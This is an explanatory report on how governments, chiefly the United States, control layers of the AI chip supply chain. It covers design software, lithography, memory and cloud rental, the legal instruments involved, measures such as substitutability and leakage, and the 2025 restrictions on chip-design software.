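# Choosing Which Layer of the AI Chip Supply Chain to Control

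## How AI chips are made and how governments restrict the chain

Advanced artificial intelligence runs on accelerators, chips that carry out enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Companies train their largest AI models on many thousands of these chips, linked in data centres. No country makes an advanced accelerator alone. The software for designing it is mostly American, the machine that prints its finest patterns is Dutch, the factory is usually in Taiwan, and the memory beside the processor usually comes from a South Korean company. Some of these stages, or layers, depend on one to three firms. A government with power over those firms can deny computing power to a buyer who can pay for it. Since 2018 the United States, with help from the Netherlands and Japan, has restricted China's access to almost every layer.

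One purpose of such controls is to slow a rival. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, likewise gives the aim as keeping the American lead while slowing China's development of competitive capabilities. The formal justification from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, is narrower. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) cites concerns about China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and high-tech surveillance. In practice the two aims are hard to separate, because an accelerator that can train a model for weapons design can also train a chatbot.

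The other purpose is to keep dangerous capability in few hands, so that governments can govern it. The most ambitious American attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out to regulate the worldwide spread of the most advanced models and of large clusters of chips. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says the rule was meant to deny access to malicious actors and grant it to buyers who accepted safety and security conditions. Its licensing requirements covered most of the world, including friendly countries, and exempted only the United States and 18 partners. BIS never enforced the rule. The two purposes can favour controlling different layers, because keeping capability in few hands means stopping anyone from gathering enough chips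 in secret, while a control on a rival has to withstand a state with an industrial budget.

### From design software to the rented hour

An accelerator begins as a design. Engineers at Nvidia, the American market leader, or its American competitors AMD and Broadcom describe what the chip should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that description into a layout of tens of billions of transistors and checks it for faults. The leading EDA suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but operates mainly in the United States, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

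The designer sends the finished layout, a computer file, to a foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC of Taiwan is the largest foundry and makes most of the world's advanced accelerators. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also run leading-edge factories, and SMIC is the most advanced foundry in China. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing, or node, with a length such as 7 nm (nanometres), though the number no longer measures any particular feature of the chip.

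Inside the factory, or fab, a thin silicon disc called a wafer passes between dozens of kinds of machine over hundreds of steps. A new fab costs $10–20 billion, and the machines make up 70–80% of that, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

Lithography determines how fine the patterns on the wafer can be. A lithography machine projects the image of a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating, and that image guides the steps that follow. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most precise kind, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which cost up to nearly $400 million each. Machines of the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV), send light of a longer wavelength through a film of water. ASML dominates that market too, and Nikon of Japan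 is its only established competitor.

Between exposures, deposition tools lay thin films on the wafer and etching tools cut the printed pattern into them. Inspection tools measure the result and find defects. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the leading suppliers.

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of vertically connected stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. According to CSIS, the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung held 53% and 38% of the HBM market in 2023, and the American firm Micron held the remaining 9%.

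Packaging joins the processor to its memory. For most advanced accelerators, this means mounting both on a thin base with much denser wiring than an ordinary circuit board. TSMC does much of this work itself. The largest specialist packaging companies are ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States.

Server makers then install the packaged accelerators, often eight to a machine, together with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. The Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build many of the world's AI servers. Dell and Supermicro are the best-known American sellers.

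At the end of the chain, cloud companies put the servers in data centres and rent them out by the hour over the internet, so a customer in Shanghai can train a model on chips that never leave Malaysia. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, lead this business. The Congressional Research Service lists them, along with Meta, as the top operators of data centres worldwide.

### The legal instruments

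The basic instrument is the export licence, a government's permission to send a given item to a given buyer. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations determine when a seller needs one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover everything inside the United States and everything of American origin anywhere in the world, so a German dealer reselling an American chip must check the same rules as the manufacturer. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on the product, the buyer and the use.

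Product-based controls apply to items on the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of goods a code. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090. The seller looks up the code and the destination to find out whether the export needs a licence.

Controls by buyer restrict exports to named organisations, mainly through the Entity List. BIS lists organisations that it considers involved, or at risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests. Exporters then need a licence to supply them, often even with goods that anyone else could buy freely. This is weaker than an embargo because BIS can grant licences. It reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. Huawei was listed throughout that period, and SMIC from December 2020. The list can also become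 outdated when companies reorganise. In November 2020, Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS did not list the new company, which resumed licensing technology from American and other foreign suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

An end-use control applies when the seller knows, or has good reason to know, that the goods will serve a forbidden purpose, such as making advanced chips in China. But that purpose can be hard to know. CSIS describes two SMIC fabs, one advanced and one for older chips, joined by an overhead track that carried wafers between them, so a machine sold for the older fab could in effect serve the advanced one. In December 2024 BIS told exporters to treat such a physical link as a warning sign. BIS controls some work by people as well as goods. Since October 2022, American citizens and residents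 have needed a licence to provide certain help to advanced Chinese chipmaking, even when the equipment is foreign.

Once a seller applies for an export license, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under a presumption of denial, BIS normally refuses but can still approve. Case-by-case review starts without that presumption. In January 2026, BIS moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) includes an estimate that this change would add about 100 applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. A presumption of denial therefore deters many sales before anyone applies for a license.

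None of this would reach a chip made in Taiwan to a Chinese design, if American law covered only American goods. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contain several versions, most of which combine a test of how the item was made with a test of where it is going or who will use it. A foreign item meets the production test in either of two ways:

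- It is the direct product of specified American technology or software.
- It comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself the direct product of such technology or software. Testing equipment counts.

The item must also be in the product category that the version of the rule applies to. The destination test may cover a country, a specially marked company on the Entity List, or a use such as a supercomputer in China. Since American tools are standard in advanced fabs, the rule lets BIS claim jurisdiction over most advanced chips, wherever they are made. BIS can enforce that claim more easily against TSMC, which depends on American customers and tools, than against a Chinese foundry that already has its machines.

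The de minimis rule applies American export controls to foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. Suppose a foreign-made machine sells for $10 million and contains $2 million of such parts. The American share is 20%, below the 25% limit for shipments to China, so the parts do not bring the machine under American law. With $3 million of such parts, they would. The limit is 10% for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. BIS has abolished the minimum for some sensitive goods. For example, a single American chip is enough to bring certain chipmaking machines under American law if they are going to China. BIS exempts some countries from this stricter rule, chiefly those whose own controls match the American ones.

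Many of these rules target Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the State Department's embargo list determines which countries belong. The group includes China but not Macau, which is why the rules often mention "Macau or Country Group D:5". Several chip controls also apply based on where a company is headquartered, so they treat the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese.

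In addition to American controls, the Netherlands and Japan license exports of chipmaking machines under their own laws. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an older forum, coordinates export controls among more than forty states. IAPS points out that new restrictions are hard to add there because the forum acts by consensus and Russia is a member.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued most of its chip rules as interim final rules, which can bind companies before the public has commented. Exporters complained about this after 2022. BIS answered in its 2023 rule that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

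### How the rules measure a chip

A control by product needs a line between restricted and unrestricted chips. American rules draw it mainly with total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) define as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies, and the calculation adds up all the processing units on the chip. In practice, the result can be found by multiplying the peak speed on the manufacturer's datasheet by the bit length, provided that speed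 does not assume the chip skips zeros. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

One important threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100, which BIS restricted in October 2022, performs 312 trillion at 16 bits, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold. TPP also adds up across the chips in a data centre. The limit of 12 million that BIS adopted for remote access in November 2026 equals about 2,400 A100s.

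TPP measures only arithmetic performance. A chip with a low TPP can still be useful if its memory is fast, and a buyer can combine many chips that each fall below the limit. BIS has therefore added other measures, including performance density (TPP per square millimetre of the relevant silicon) and memory bandwidth.

### Chronology

On 13 August 2018 President Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act, the legal basis for the rules that followed. In 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List and persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei and added SMIC to the Entity List. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines in stages from 7 to 21 October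 2022. In October 2023 BIS revised the thresholds for chips and the controls on machines. On 2 December 2024 it announced controls on HBM, two new foreign direct product rules and 140 additions to the Entity List, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule and a rule on how foundries check their customers. On 19 November 2026 a rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centres took effect and formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

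American documents from late 2026 use the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", in line with an executive order that replaced the old term. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still wrote "artificial intelligence" in January 2026, but its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses the new term. An "SI semiconductor" in these documents is an AI chip, regardless of how capable the models running on it are.

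## Four measures for comparing control points

Controls on lithography machines and on rented computing power both aim to leave the buyer with less computing power, but they can fail in different ways. The buyer may find another supplier, get the restricted product anyway, or learn to make its own. Enforcement may also cost more than the government and its companies are willing to spend. Four measures cover these failures. Substitutability is how well, and at what cost, the buyer can replace the restricted product with another. Enforcement cost is what regulators and firms spend on licensing, checking and prosecuting to make the restriction hold. Leakage is the quantity of the product, or of its services, that still reaches the buyer. Time to circumvention is the time from the day the restriction takes effect until the buyer has an adequate replacement in volume.

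### Substitutability

Businesses often do best to choose the network or supplier that others already use. As *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues, this leaves many global networks with a few hubs that are very hard to avoid, and a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others. The state can cut them off from the hub (the "chokepoint effect") or collect information about everyone who passes through it (the "panopticon effect").

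A state needs suitable institutions at home as well as authority over the hub. In Farrell and Newman's case studies, the United States and its allies could both gather information and cut others out through SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. On the internet, the United States could gather information but had no domestic institutions for cutting other states out. Chips were not one of their cases and fit the theory imperfectly, because factories buy EUV machines from ASML as the only maker, whether or not other factories do. Authority still matters for chips, though, since Washington depended on the Dutch government to stop EUV sales to China.

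How much of the supply a coalition has to control is an economic question. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country that threatens to cut off foreign firms unless they meet its demands. A firm complies only if doing so would hurt it less than losing the supply, so the size of that loss sets the limit of the country's power. Chip controls often come with no demand, and in those cases the same loss measures the damage they do.

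Suppose the buyer divides its spending among suppliers whose products partly replace one another. Suppliers with a share *s* of that spending withdraw. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how readily the buyer switches: when one supplier's relative price rises by 1%, the buyer's relative purchases from it fall by about σ%. For σ greater than 1, the buyer's effective price rises by this factor:

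price factor = (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

The effective price is the cost of getting the same useful result from the remaining suppliers. The formula follows from the standard price index in trade economics. That index, raised to the power 1 − σ, is a sum with one term per supplier, each proportional to the supplier's share of spending. If suppliers with a combined share s withdraw, a fraction 1 − s of the sum remains, and raising that fraction to the power 1/(1 − σ) gives the factor above.

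With σ = 2, losing suppliers that account for 80% of the buyer's spending multiplies the price by 5, and losing 95% multiplies it by 20. With σ = 5, the products are much closer substitutes, and the price rises by factors of only about 1.5 and 2.1. The last few suppliers outside a coalition therefore matter most. At σ = 2, expanding a coalition from 80% to 95% of the market quadruples the buyer's price, while a first member with a 15% share, acting alone, would raise it by about 18%.

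Clayton and colleagues found this pattern in finance, where the United States and its allies often supply more than 80 or 90% of the financial services a country imports. With their elasticity of 1.78 for these services, the price factor is about 19 when the coalition controls 90% of supply and about 8 when it controls 80%. A rival provider with a tenth of the market can therefore greatly reduce the coalition's power while gaining little power itself.

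The buyer's own industry also limits the price rise. Suppose a country buys 10% of its machines at home and gets 95% of the rest from a coalition, with σ = 2 throughout. The coalition's share of total spending is then 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%, and the price rises about sevenfold instead of twentyfold. The localisation rate, the share of a country's purchases that comes from its own producers, is therefore among the most useful figures to have.

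The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell the buyer as much as it wants at their old prices, which a toolmaker with a full order book cannot do. Clayton and colleagues describe their estimates as medium-run and leave out the time it takes to build new capacity, so the early damage could be considerably worse. The formula also breaks down at s = 1, where the price becomes infinite. This happens if the market is defined as EUV machines alone. If the market includes all lithography, a fab can often use immersion DUV machines and print a layer in several passes (multipatterning), so the loss is finite and takes the form of higher costs and lower output.

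To estimate *s*, an analyst needs each supplier's sales to the particular buyer, since world market shares may be quite different. The elasticity is harder to estimate because economists usually infer it from how trade responded to past price changes, and there is little such history for a machine with one or two makers. For such a machine, an engineering comparison of cost, output per hour and defect rates is better evidence.

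American law has a cruder test of substitutability, called foreign availability. Under the regulations on eCFR, an item meets the test if it is available in fact to the restricted country from a source outside the United States, in comparable quality and in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. BIS made this finding in 2015 for anisotropic plasma dry etching tools, which cut patterns straight down into the wafer. It decided that it should lift the control. *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China*, a Substack commentary, recounts that case and a 2002 finding by Congress's audit office. The auditors judged the earlier controls on chipmaking tools ineffective because the United States was the only country applying them, which means *s* in the formula was too small.

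### Enforcement cost

The cost of enforcement depends largely on how many items must be watched and how many places they could be. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, pointed out that chipmaking machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the manufacturer's help to install. An accelerator fits in a suitcase. To use invented figures, if inspecting one site costs $20,000, checking every machine in 20 fabs once a year costs $400,000, while checking accelerators across 2,000 data centres costs $40 million.

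Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect can reduce the work of enforcement, because some companies already have the information regulators need. A company that services its own machines knows where they are, and a cloud company can see how much computing each customer uses. Where sellers have no contact with the product after delivery, regulators must gather this information themselves.

This measure requires data, split by layer, on licence applications, the staff hours spent on them, inspections, prosecutions, and companies' spending on compliance. Data on company spending are the hardest to find. Delay is also a burden. In 2019, according to Khan, American employers waited nearly seven weeks on average for licences to share controlled technology with Chinese staff, and some waited eight months.

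A low enforcement cost can mean that a control does very little. In 2018 American exporters filed only seven licence applications to sell chipmaking tools to China, and officials approved all seven. Exports of these tools more than doubled between 2014 and 2019, which CSET attributed mainly to the shrinking number of tools that needed a licence. Dividing the cost of enforcement by the computing power that the restriction keeps from the buyer gives a fairer comparison.

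### Leakage

The unit for measuring leakage should suit the layer: accelerators weighted by performance, stacks of HBM, or machines weighted by how many wafers they can process. For rented computing, the natural unit is time. A company that rents 1,000 accelerators abroad for six months has used the equivalent of 500 for a year, although no chip has crossed its border and customs records would not show the rental. Tech Policy Press describes a Shanghai startup that used Nvidia's Blackwell systems in this way, through an arrangement routed via Indonesia.

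Software fits the definition badly. One pirated copy of a design program can serve a whole company, so whether any working, up-to-date copy gets through matters far more than how many do.

Separating leakage from substitution also takes care. If Nvidia slows a chip to just under a legal limit and sells it openly, the chip is a substitute, because no rule restricts it. But CSIS notes that the 2022 limit on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, was easy to get around because manufacturers could sell chips whose speed buyers could adjust after purchase. A chip adjusted to run above the limit counts as leakage.

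Prosecutions and seizures give a minimum estimate of leakage, because they cover only what the authorities found. Analysts can narrow the range by comparing manufacturers' shipments with known installations, or one country's recorded exports with another's recorded imports. They must also avoid double counting. For example, a smuggled etching tool counts as leakage in a tally of tools, but the accelerators it helps make count as Chinese output in a tally of accelerators.

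### Time to circumvention

A high market share does not make a control last if buyers can replace the product quickly. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and when Beijing curbed exports, stores ran out. Within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. China also refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, but these are harder to replace because a typical mining project takes nine years to reach production. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman 2026) uses masks as an example of a false chokepoint and rare earths as an example of a real one.

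Over time, what matters is the total supply the buyer has managed to obtain. By the end of year *T* this is:

supply obtained = stock at the start + leakage up to year T + domestic output up to year T

The share denied is the percentage by which this total falls short of what the buyer would have bought without the control. In an invented example, a buyer who would have bought 100 accelerators a year stockpiles 100 before the control takes effect. Another 20 leak through each year, and domestic production begins in the third year.

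| Year | Leakage | Domestic output | Total obtained, with stock | Total without the control | Share denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 120 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 140 | 200 | 30% |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 190 | 300 | 37% |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 270 | 400 | 33% |
| 5 | 20 | 90 | 380 | 500 | 24% |

The control's effect starts late, peaks and then fades, so it would look like a failure after one year and a success after three. In year 5 the buyer obtains 110 accelerators, more than it would have bought without the control. If the domestic accelerators are good enough, the time to circumvention is therefore just over four years, although the buyer's cumulative total is still 120 accelerators lower than it would have been without the control.

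Small changes to the case show where a government's effort might achieve the most. Without the stockpile, the control would deny 80% in each of the first two years and 44% over five years, up from 24%. Halving the leakage would instead raise the five-year figure to 34%, and delaying domestic production by one year would raise it to 42%. These rankings depend on the invented numbers, but they suggest why a government might prefer controlling machines to chasing smuggled chips, and why advance warning weakens a control by allowing time to stockpile.

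The guess about what the buyer would have bought can matter more than any of this. If unrestricted purchases had doubled every year from 100, they would have totaled 3,100 over five years, and the same supply would mean that 88% of them had been denied. Demand for AI chips has grown fast enough to make this a serious problem for any estimate.

Domestic output is also difficult to measure. It depends on how many wafers a factory processes, how many chips fit on each, how many of those chips work, and whether there is enough memory for them, because the scarcest input limits the total. A demonstration model is weak evidence of volume production, since Khan notes that ASML sold its first EUV machine in 2010 and needed another decade to make the technology viable for mass production.

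The buyer also starts adapting before the control arrives. In Clayton and colleagues' model, governments that expect pressure subsidise domestic alternatives in advance, and those alternatives improve as more firms use them. The dominant country can therefore keep more of its power by credibly promising to limit how it uses it. Fishman similarly argues against tightening controls step by step, because the target starts adapting at the first restriction and later ones have less effect. For chips, substitutability measured on the day a control is imposed will overstate how strong the control will be a few years later.

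### The 2021 comparison

Khan's brief, which predates the broad controls of 2022, is an early attempt to compare the layers. Its aim was to keep China dependent on imported advanced chips, which the United States and its allies would sell freely for civilian use but refuse to the military, the state and human-rights abusers. Policy since 2022 has gone further and restricted advanced chips for nearly all Chinese buyers.

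Khan considered a chokepoint more robust if the product met four criteria:

- It is a physical thing that is difficult to steal or copy.
- It is expensive.
- Making it takes know-how that people learn only by practice.
- Few companies supply it, especially because high capital costs and economies of scale keep others out.

The brief then compared five ways of slowing the construction of Chinese fabs.

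| Option | Governments needed | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography only | Netherlands and Japan, working with the US | Simple, and easy to aim at particular nodes | The Dutch may refuse, and China can concentrate its subsidies on one gap |
| Other tools only | US and Japan, plus others for some tools | Works without the Dutch | Complex, and China is closest to making these tools itself |
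| All tools | US, Netherlands and Japan, plus others for some tools | China must replace everything at once | The most licensing work |
| Materials | US, Japan and South Korea, plus Taiwan for masks | Fabs use up light-sensitive coatings and must keep buying them | More governments must agree |
| Design software for fabs | US | American firms held 96% of the market | Export law may not cover a fab that only sends data to the software company |

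The ranking is a decision tree without scores. Khan regarded EUV and immersion DUV machines as China's most important chokepoints. Controlling lithography alone would have much of the effect of controlling every tool, because a fab that cannot print at a given node has no reason to buy the other tools for it. Khan still favoured controlling all the tools if every necessary government agreed. That would insure against a Chinese breakthrough in lithography, and American companies would share the sacrifice that the United States was asking of the Dutch and Japanese. If the Netherlands refused, the fallback was to control only the other tools. Khan would add controls on materials and software for fabs to the controls on tools.

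Software for Chinese chip designers ranked much lower, as a backup in case the controls on fabs failed. Software is easy to copy, so Khan expected piracy to weaken the control while American firms lost revenue. This high leakage outweighed the software's low substitutability, even though it looked like an excellent chokepoint by market share.

The brief also covers how advanced a fab should be before the restrictions apply. Khan estimated that if China could make only chips older than 28 nm, those chips would cost 13 times as much as 5 nm chips for the same work. They would cost five times as much with a 16 nm limit and less than twice as much with a 5 nm limit. Stricter limits would also cost toolmakers more. Over two years, toolmakers in the participating countries would lose about $6.3 billion in gross margin with a 28 nm limit and $920 million with a 16 nm limit. Khan thought either of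 these limits would last longer than a 45 nm limit, since China already had substantial capacity at 45 nm.

Later writers have mostly argued about whether controlling one layer is enough. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a Washington think tank, still preferred allied controls on tools to blanket restrictions on chips, arguing that it is easier "to control the fishing rod than the fish". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) assumes that buyers will get round any single control, and proposes combining limits on computing power for training with controls on the use of finished models and checks on cloud customers. This resembles Khan's case for controlling all the tools at once, applied further down the chain.

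In September 2023, Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone appeared with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, well beyond the 14/16 nm limit in the American rules. CSIS treats the phone as dramatic proof that Washington underestimated China's ability to work around technical thresholds. It is weaker evidence against Khan's analysis, because Khan had written that a ban on EUV machines alone would still let Chinese fabs reach 7 nm. Khan had also wanted a ban on immersion DUV machines, which Chinese fabs had continued to buy.

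Khan underestimated the risk of diversion. An overhead track between SMIC's two fabs let the company move wafers between them without moving the machines. In the brief, Khan had rated the risk low because the machines are so hard to move, and had suggested inspections or refusing to supply any company that owned an advanced fab.

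## Chip design software

Nobody can lay out an advanced chip by hand, and three companies sell most of the software used to design them. By market share, this is one of the most concentrated layers of the supply chain. Khan still ranked it low in 2021 because software is easy to copy. American restrictions in 2022 and 2025, and the Chinese response to them, provide some evidence on whether that ranking was right.

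### From code to layout

Engineers begin by writing code that describes how data moves through the chip at each tick of its clock and what arithmetic happens on the way. Much of this code is not new. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, estimate that companies write only 20–30% of it specially for most modern designs, and reuse or license the rest as ready-made blocks. The design then passes through several kinds of EDA tool:

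1. Simulators run the code against millions of test inputs, and proof tools check that certain errors can never occur. This verification takes up to 70% of the effort on a project. Large companies also load the design into an emulator, a machine that imitates the unfinished chip about 1,000 times faster than simulation software can.
2. A synthesis tool turns the code into a network of logic gates, picking each gate from a catalogue that usually comes from the foundry.
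3. Placement and routing tools give every gate a position and connect the gates with wires, in as many as 19 layers of metal for an AI processor.
4. Timing tools calculate whether every signal arrives before the next tick. A 5 GHz clock ticks every 0.2 nanoseconds, so a single path that takes 0.21 nanoseconds forces that part of the chip to run slower.
5. Sign-off tools repeat the checks for many combinations of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation. They also confirm that the layout obeys the foundry's geometric rules and matches the intended circuit.

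*EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) notes that a team that changes its synthesis tool has to redo every later step. It estimates that an error that survives into a leading-edge chip costs $50–100 million and causes 6–12 months of delay. A designer therefore has little reason to save on licences by using a tool that misses a few more errors.

From synthesis onwards, the tools need data about the factory that will make the chip. The foundry supplies this data in a process design kit, which contains the size, speed and power use of each gate, the electrical properties of the wires, and the geometric rules. At 3 nm there are more than 25,000 rules. Foundries develop the kits with the EDA companies about two years before production and specify which sign-off tools customers must use. They also keep the kits secret, so a new EDA company needs a foundry's cooperation as well as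 good code. A Chinese EDA company can hope for SMIC's cooperation, but TSMC has little reason to show it an unreleased process.

### Three suppliers

Synopsys held 32% of the world market in 2024, Cadence 29% and Siemens 13%, or 74% in all, according to TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025). Kundojjala and colleagues put the total at more than 85%, partly because they include Ansys, a maker of simulation software that Synopsys bought in 2025. In China, the three companies' combined share is more than 80% according to the trade publication EE Times China, cited by TrendForce, and more than 70% according to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in RTHK's *Chip design firm Synopsys forced to stop Chinese sales* (2025).

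In the price formula from the previous section, with an elasticity of 2, losing suppliers with 70–80% of the market multiplies the buyer's effective price by between 3.3 and 5. This probably understates the damage, because the formula assumes that products can substitute for one another. A synthesis program cannot replace a timing checker, so each kind of tool needs its own figure. Synopsys has more than 90% of the market for timing sign-off, and Siemens has more than 85% for checking layouts against the foundry's rules. Losing suppliers with 90% of a market raises the effective price tenfold. The US government can also act without an ally's consent, since even Siemens, a German company, runs its EDA business mainly from the United States.

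### The 2022 rule

A BIS (2022) rule dated 15 August restricts software specially designed for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors. The software restriction took effect on 14 October 2022. The gate is the electrode that switches a transistor on and off. In a gate-all-around transistor, it surrounds the channel that carries the current, which gives better control when the transistor is very small. BIS (2022) called the technology key to reaching 3 nm and below in its announcement of the rule.

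At the time, no Chinese foundry could make such chips in volume. Even SMIC's 7 nm process, which appeared in Huawei's phone a year later, uses an older kind of transistor. The rule mainly affected Chinese companies that wanted to use the newest processes at TSMC or Samsung, and did not restrict the design tools for SMIC's own processes.

### The ban of May to July 2025

The next restriction was far broader and lasted about six weeks. On 23 May 2025, BIS told Cadence that it now needed a licence to supply EDA software and technology if any party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere (Export Compliance Daily, 2025, citing Cadence's filing). Siemens received a letter with the same date. Synopsys received one on 29 May and then suspended the financial forecast it had issued the day before.

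BIS had traditionally used such "is informed" letters to restrict sales to particular organisations, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). This time it treated all of China as a diversion risk. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so smaller suppliers faced no new requirement.

Chinese customers could keep using software already installed on their own computers, but they could not get updates, patches or other services. Synopsys closed its support site to them. It also applied the ban to foreign companies' employees working in China, according to Tech Monitor. By mid-June it had resumed some sales of hardware and ready-made design blocks but still wasn't selling its main tools there, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025). The two product codes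 in Cadence's letter, 3D991 and 3E991, cover software and technology but not hardware, which may explain why hardware sales could resume.

The six-week ban is a poor guide to the effects of a lasting one, which would have hurt more because most customers rent their tools. Synopsys and Cadence earn 70–83% of their revenue from subscriptions and other time-limited arrangements, and a customer who stops paying loses access. Renewals would presumably have needed a licence too. If contracts run for three years and expire evenly, about 4% would expire in forty days, compared with a third in a full year.

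On 2 July Synopsys (2025) announced that BIS had withdrawn the restrictions, and Siemens said the next day that it had restored full access. BIS had justified the letters by the risk of military use, and nothing suggests that this risk had fallen by July. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) instead attributes the ban to China's slowness in approving rare earth exports. TrendForce reported that Washington lifted the ban on condition that Beijing keep its promise to speed up those approvals. Chinese designers lost little from the ban, but they learned that the US could cut off their tools within a week.

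### Copies, foreign offices and a false name

Besides copying the software, a company can get around a ban by moving its designers abroad. As Cadence described them, the restrictions in the 2025 letters depended on where the parties were, not who owned them, so a civilian Chinese company's design office in Singapore may well not have been covered.

Old copies of design software lose value as foundries issue new process design kits, but they lose it slowly in China because controls on chipmaking machines have held back the country's foundries. A program that can handle SMIC's 7 nm process stays useful as long as SMIC makes 7 nm chips.

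Sellers can also evade a list of forbidden buyers by using an alias, as Cadence's dealings with a Chinese military university showed. BIS put the National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in February 2015 because American officials believed its supercomputer work supported nuclear explosion simulations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's export control officer told staff about the listing the same day. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under the name Central South CAD Center. Its employees installed hardware on the campus, and university staff downloaded software from Cadence's own portals. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".

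BIS (2025) counted 56 violations between September 2015 and September 2020, involving hardware, software and technology worth $45.3 million. After freezing the account, Cadence agreed to transfer its contracts to Phytium, a chip company with close links to the university, which led to two more violations. On 28 July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. It will pay a little over $140 million in total, about three times the value of the exports.

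Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect should have worked well here, because Cadence knew its customer. The alias's address on file was 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, and the U.S. Department of Justice noted that it closely resembled the university's address, 54 Deya Road. But Cadence's Chinese sales staff earned commissions, and some of them hid the customer's identity from the company's compliance staff.

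### How far Chinese tools have come

Empyrean is the largest Chinese EDA supplier. In October 2026 its chairman, Liu Weiping, said that Chinese products covered 85% of the range of EDA tools, up from less than 30%, according to Eastmoney's *华大九天刘伟平：国产EDA工具覆盖率已提升到85%* (2026). He also said that the industry still could not support the whole chain and that some tools needed to perform better. He said Chinese suppliers had more than half the home market in tools for flat-panel displays, memory chips and wafer manufacturing, but he gave no such figure for digital logic, the kind of design an AI processor needs.

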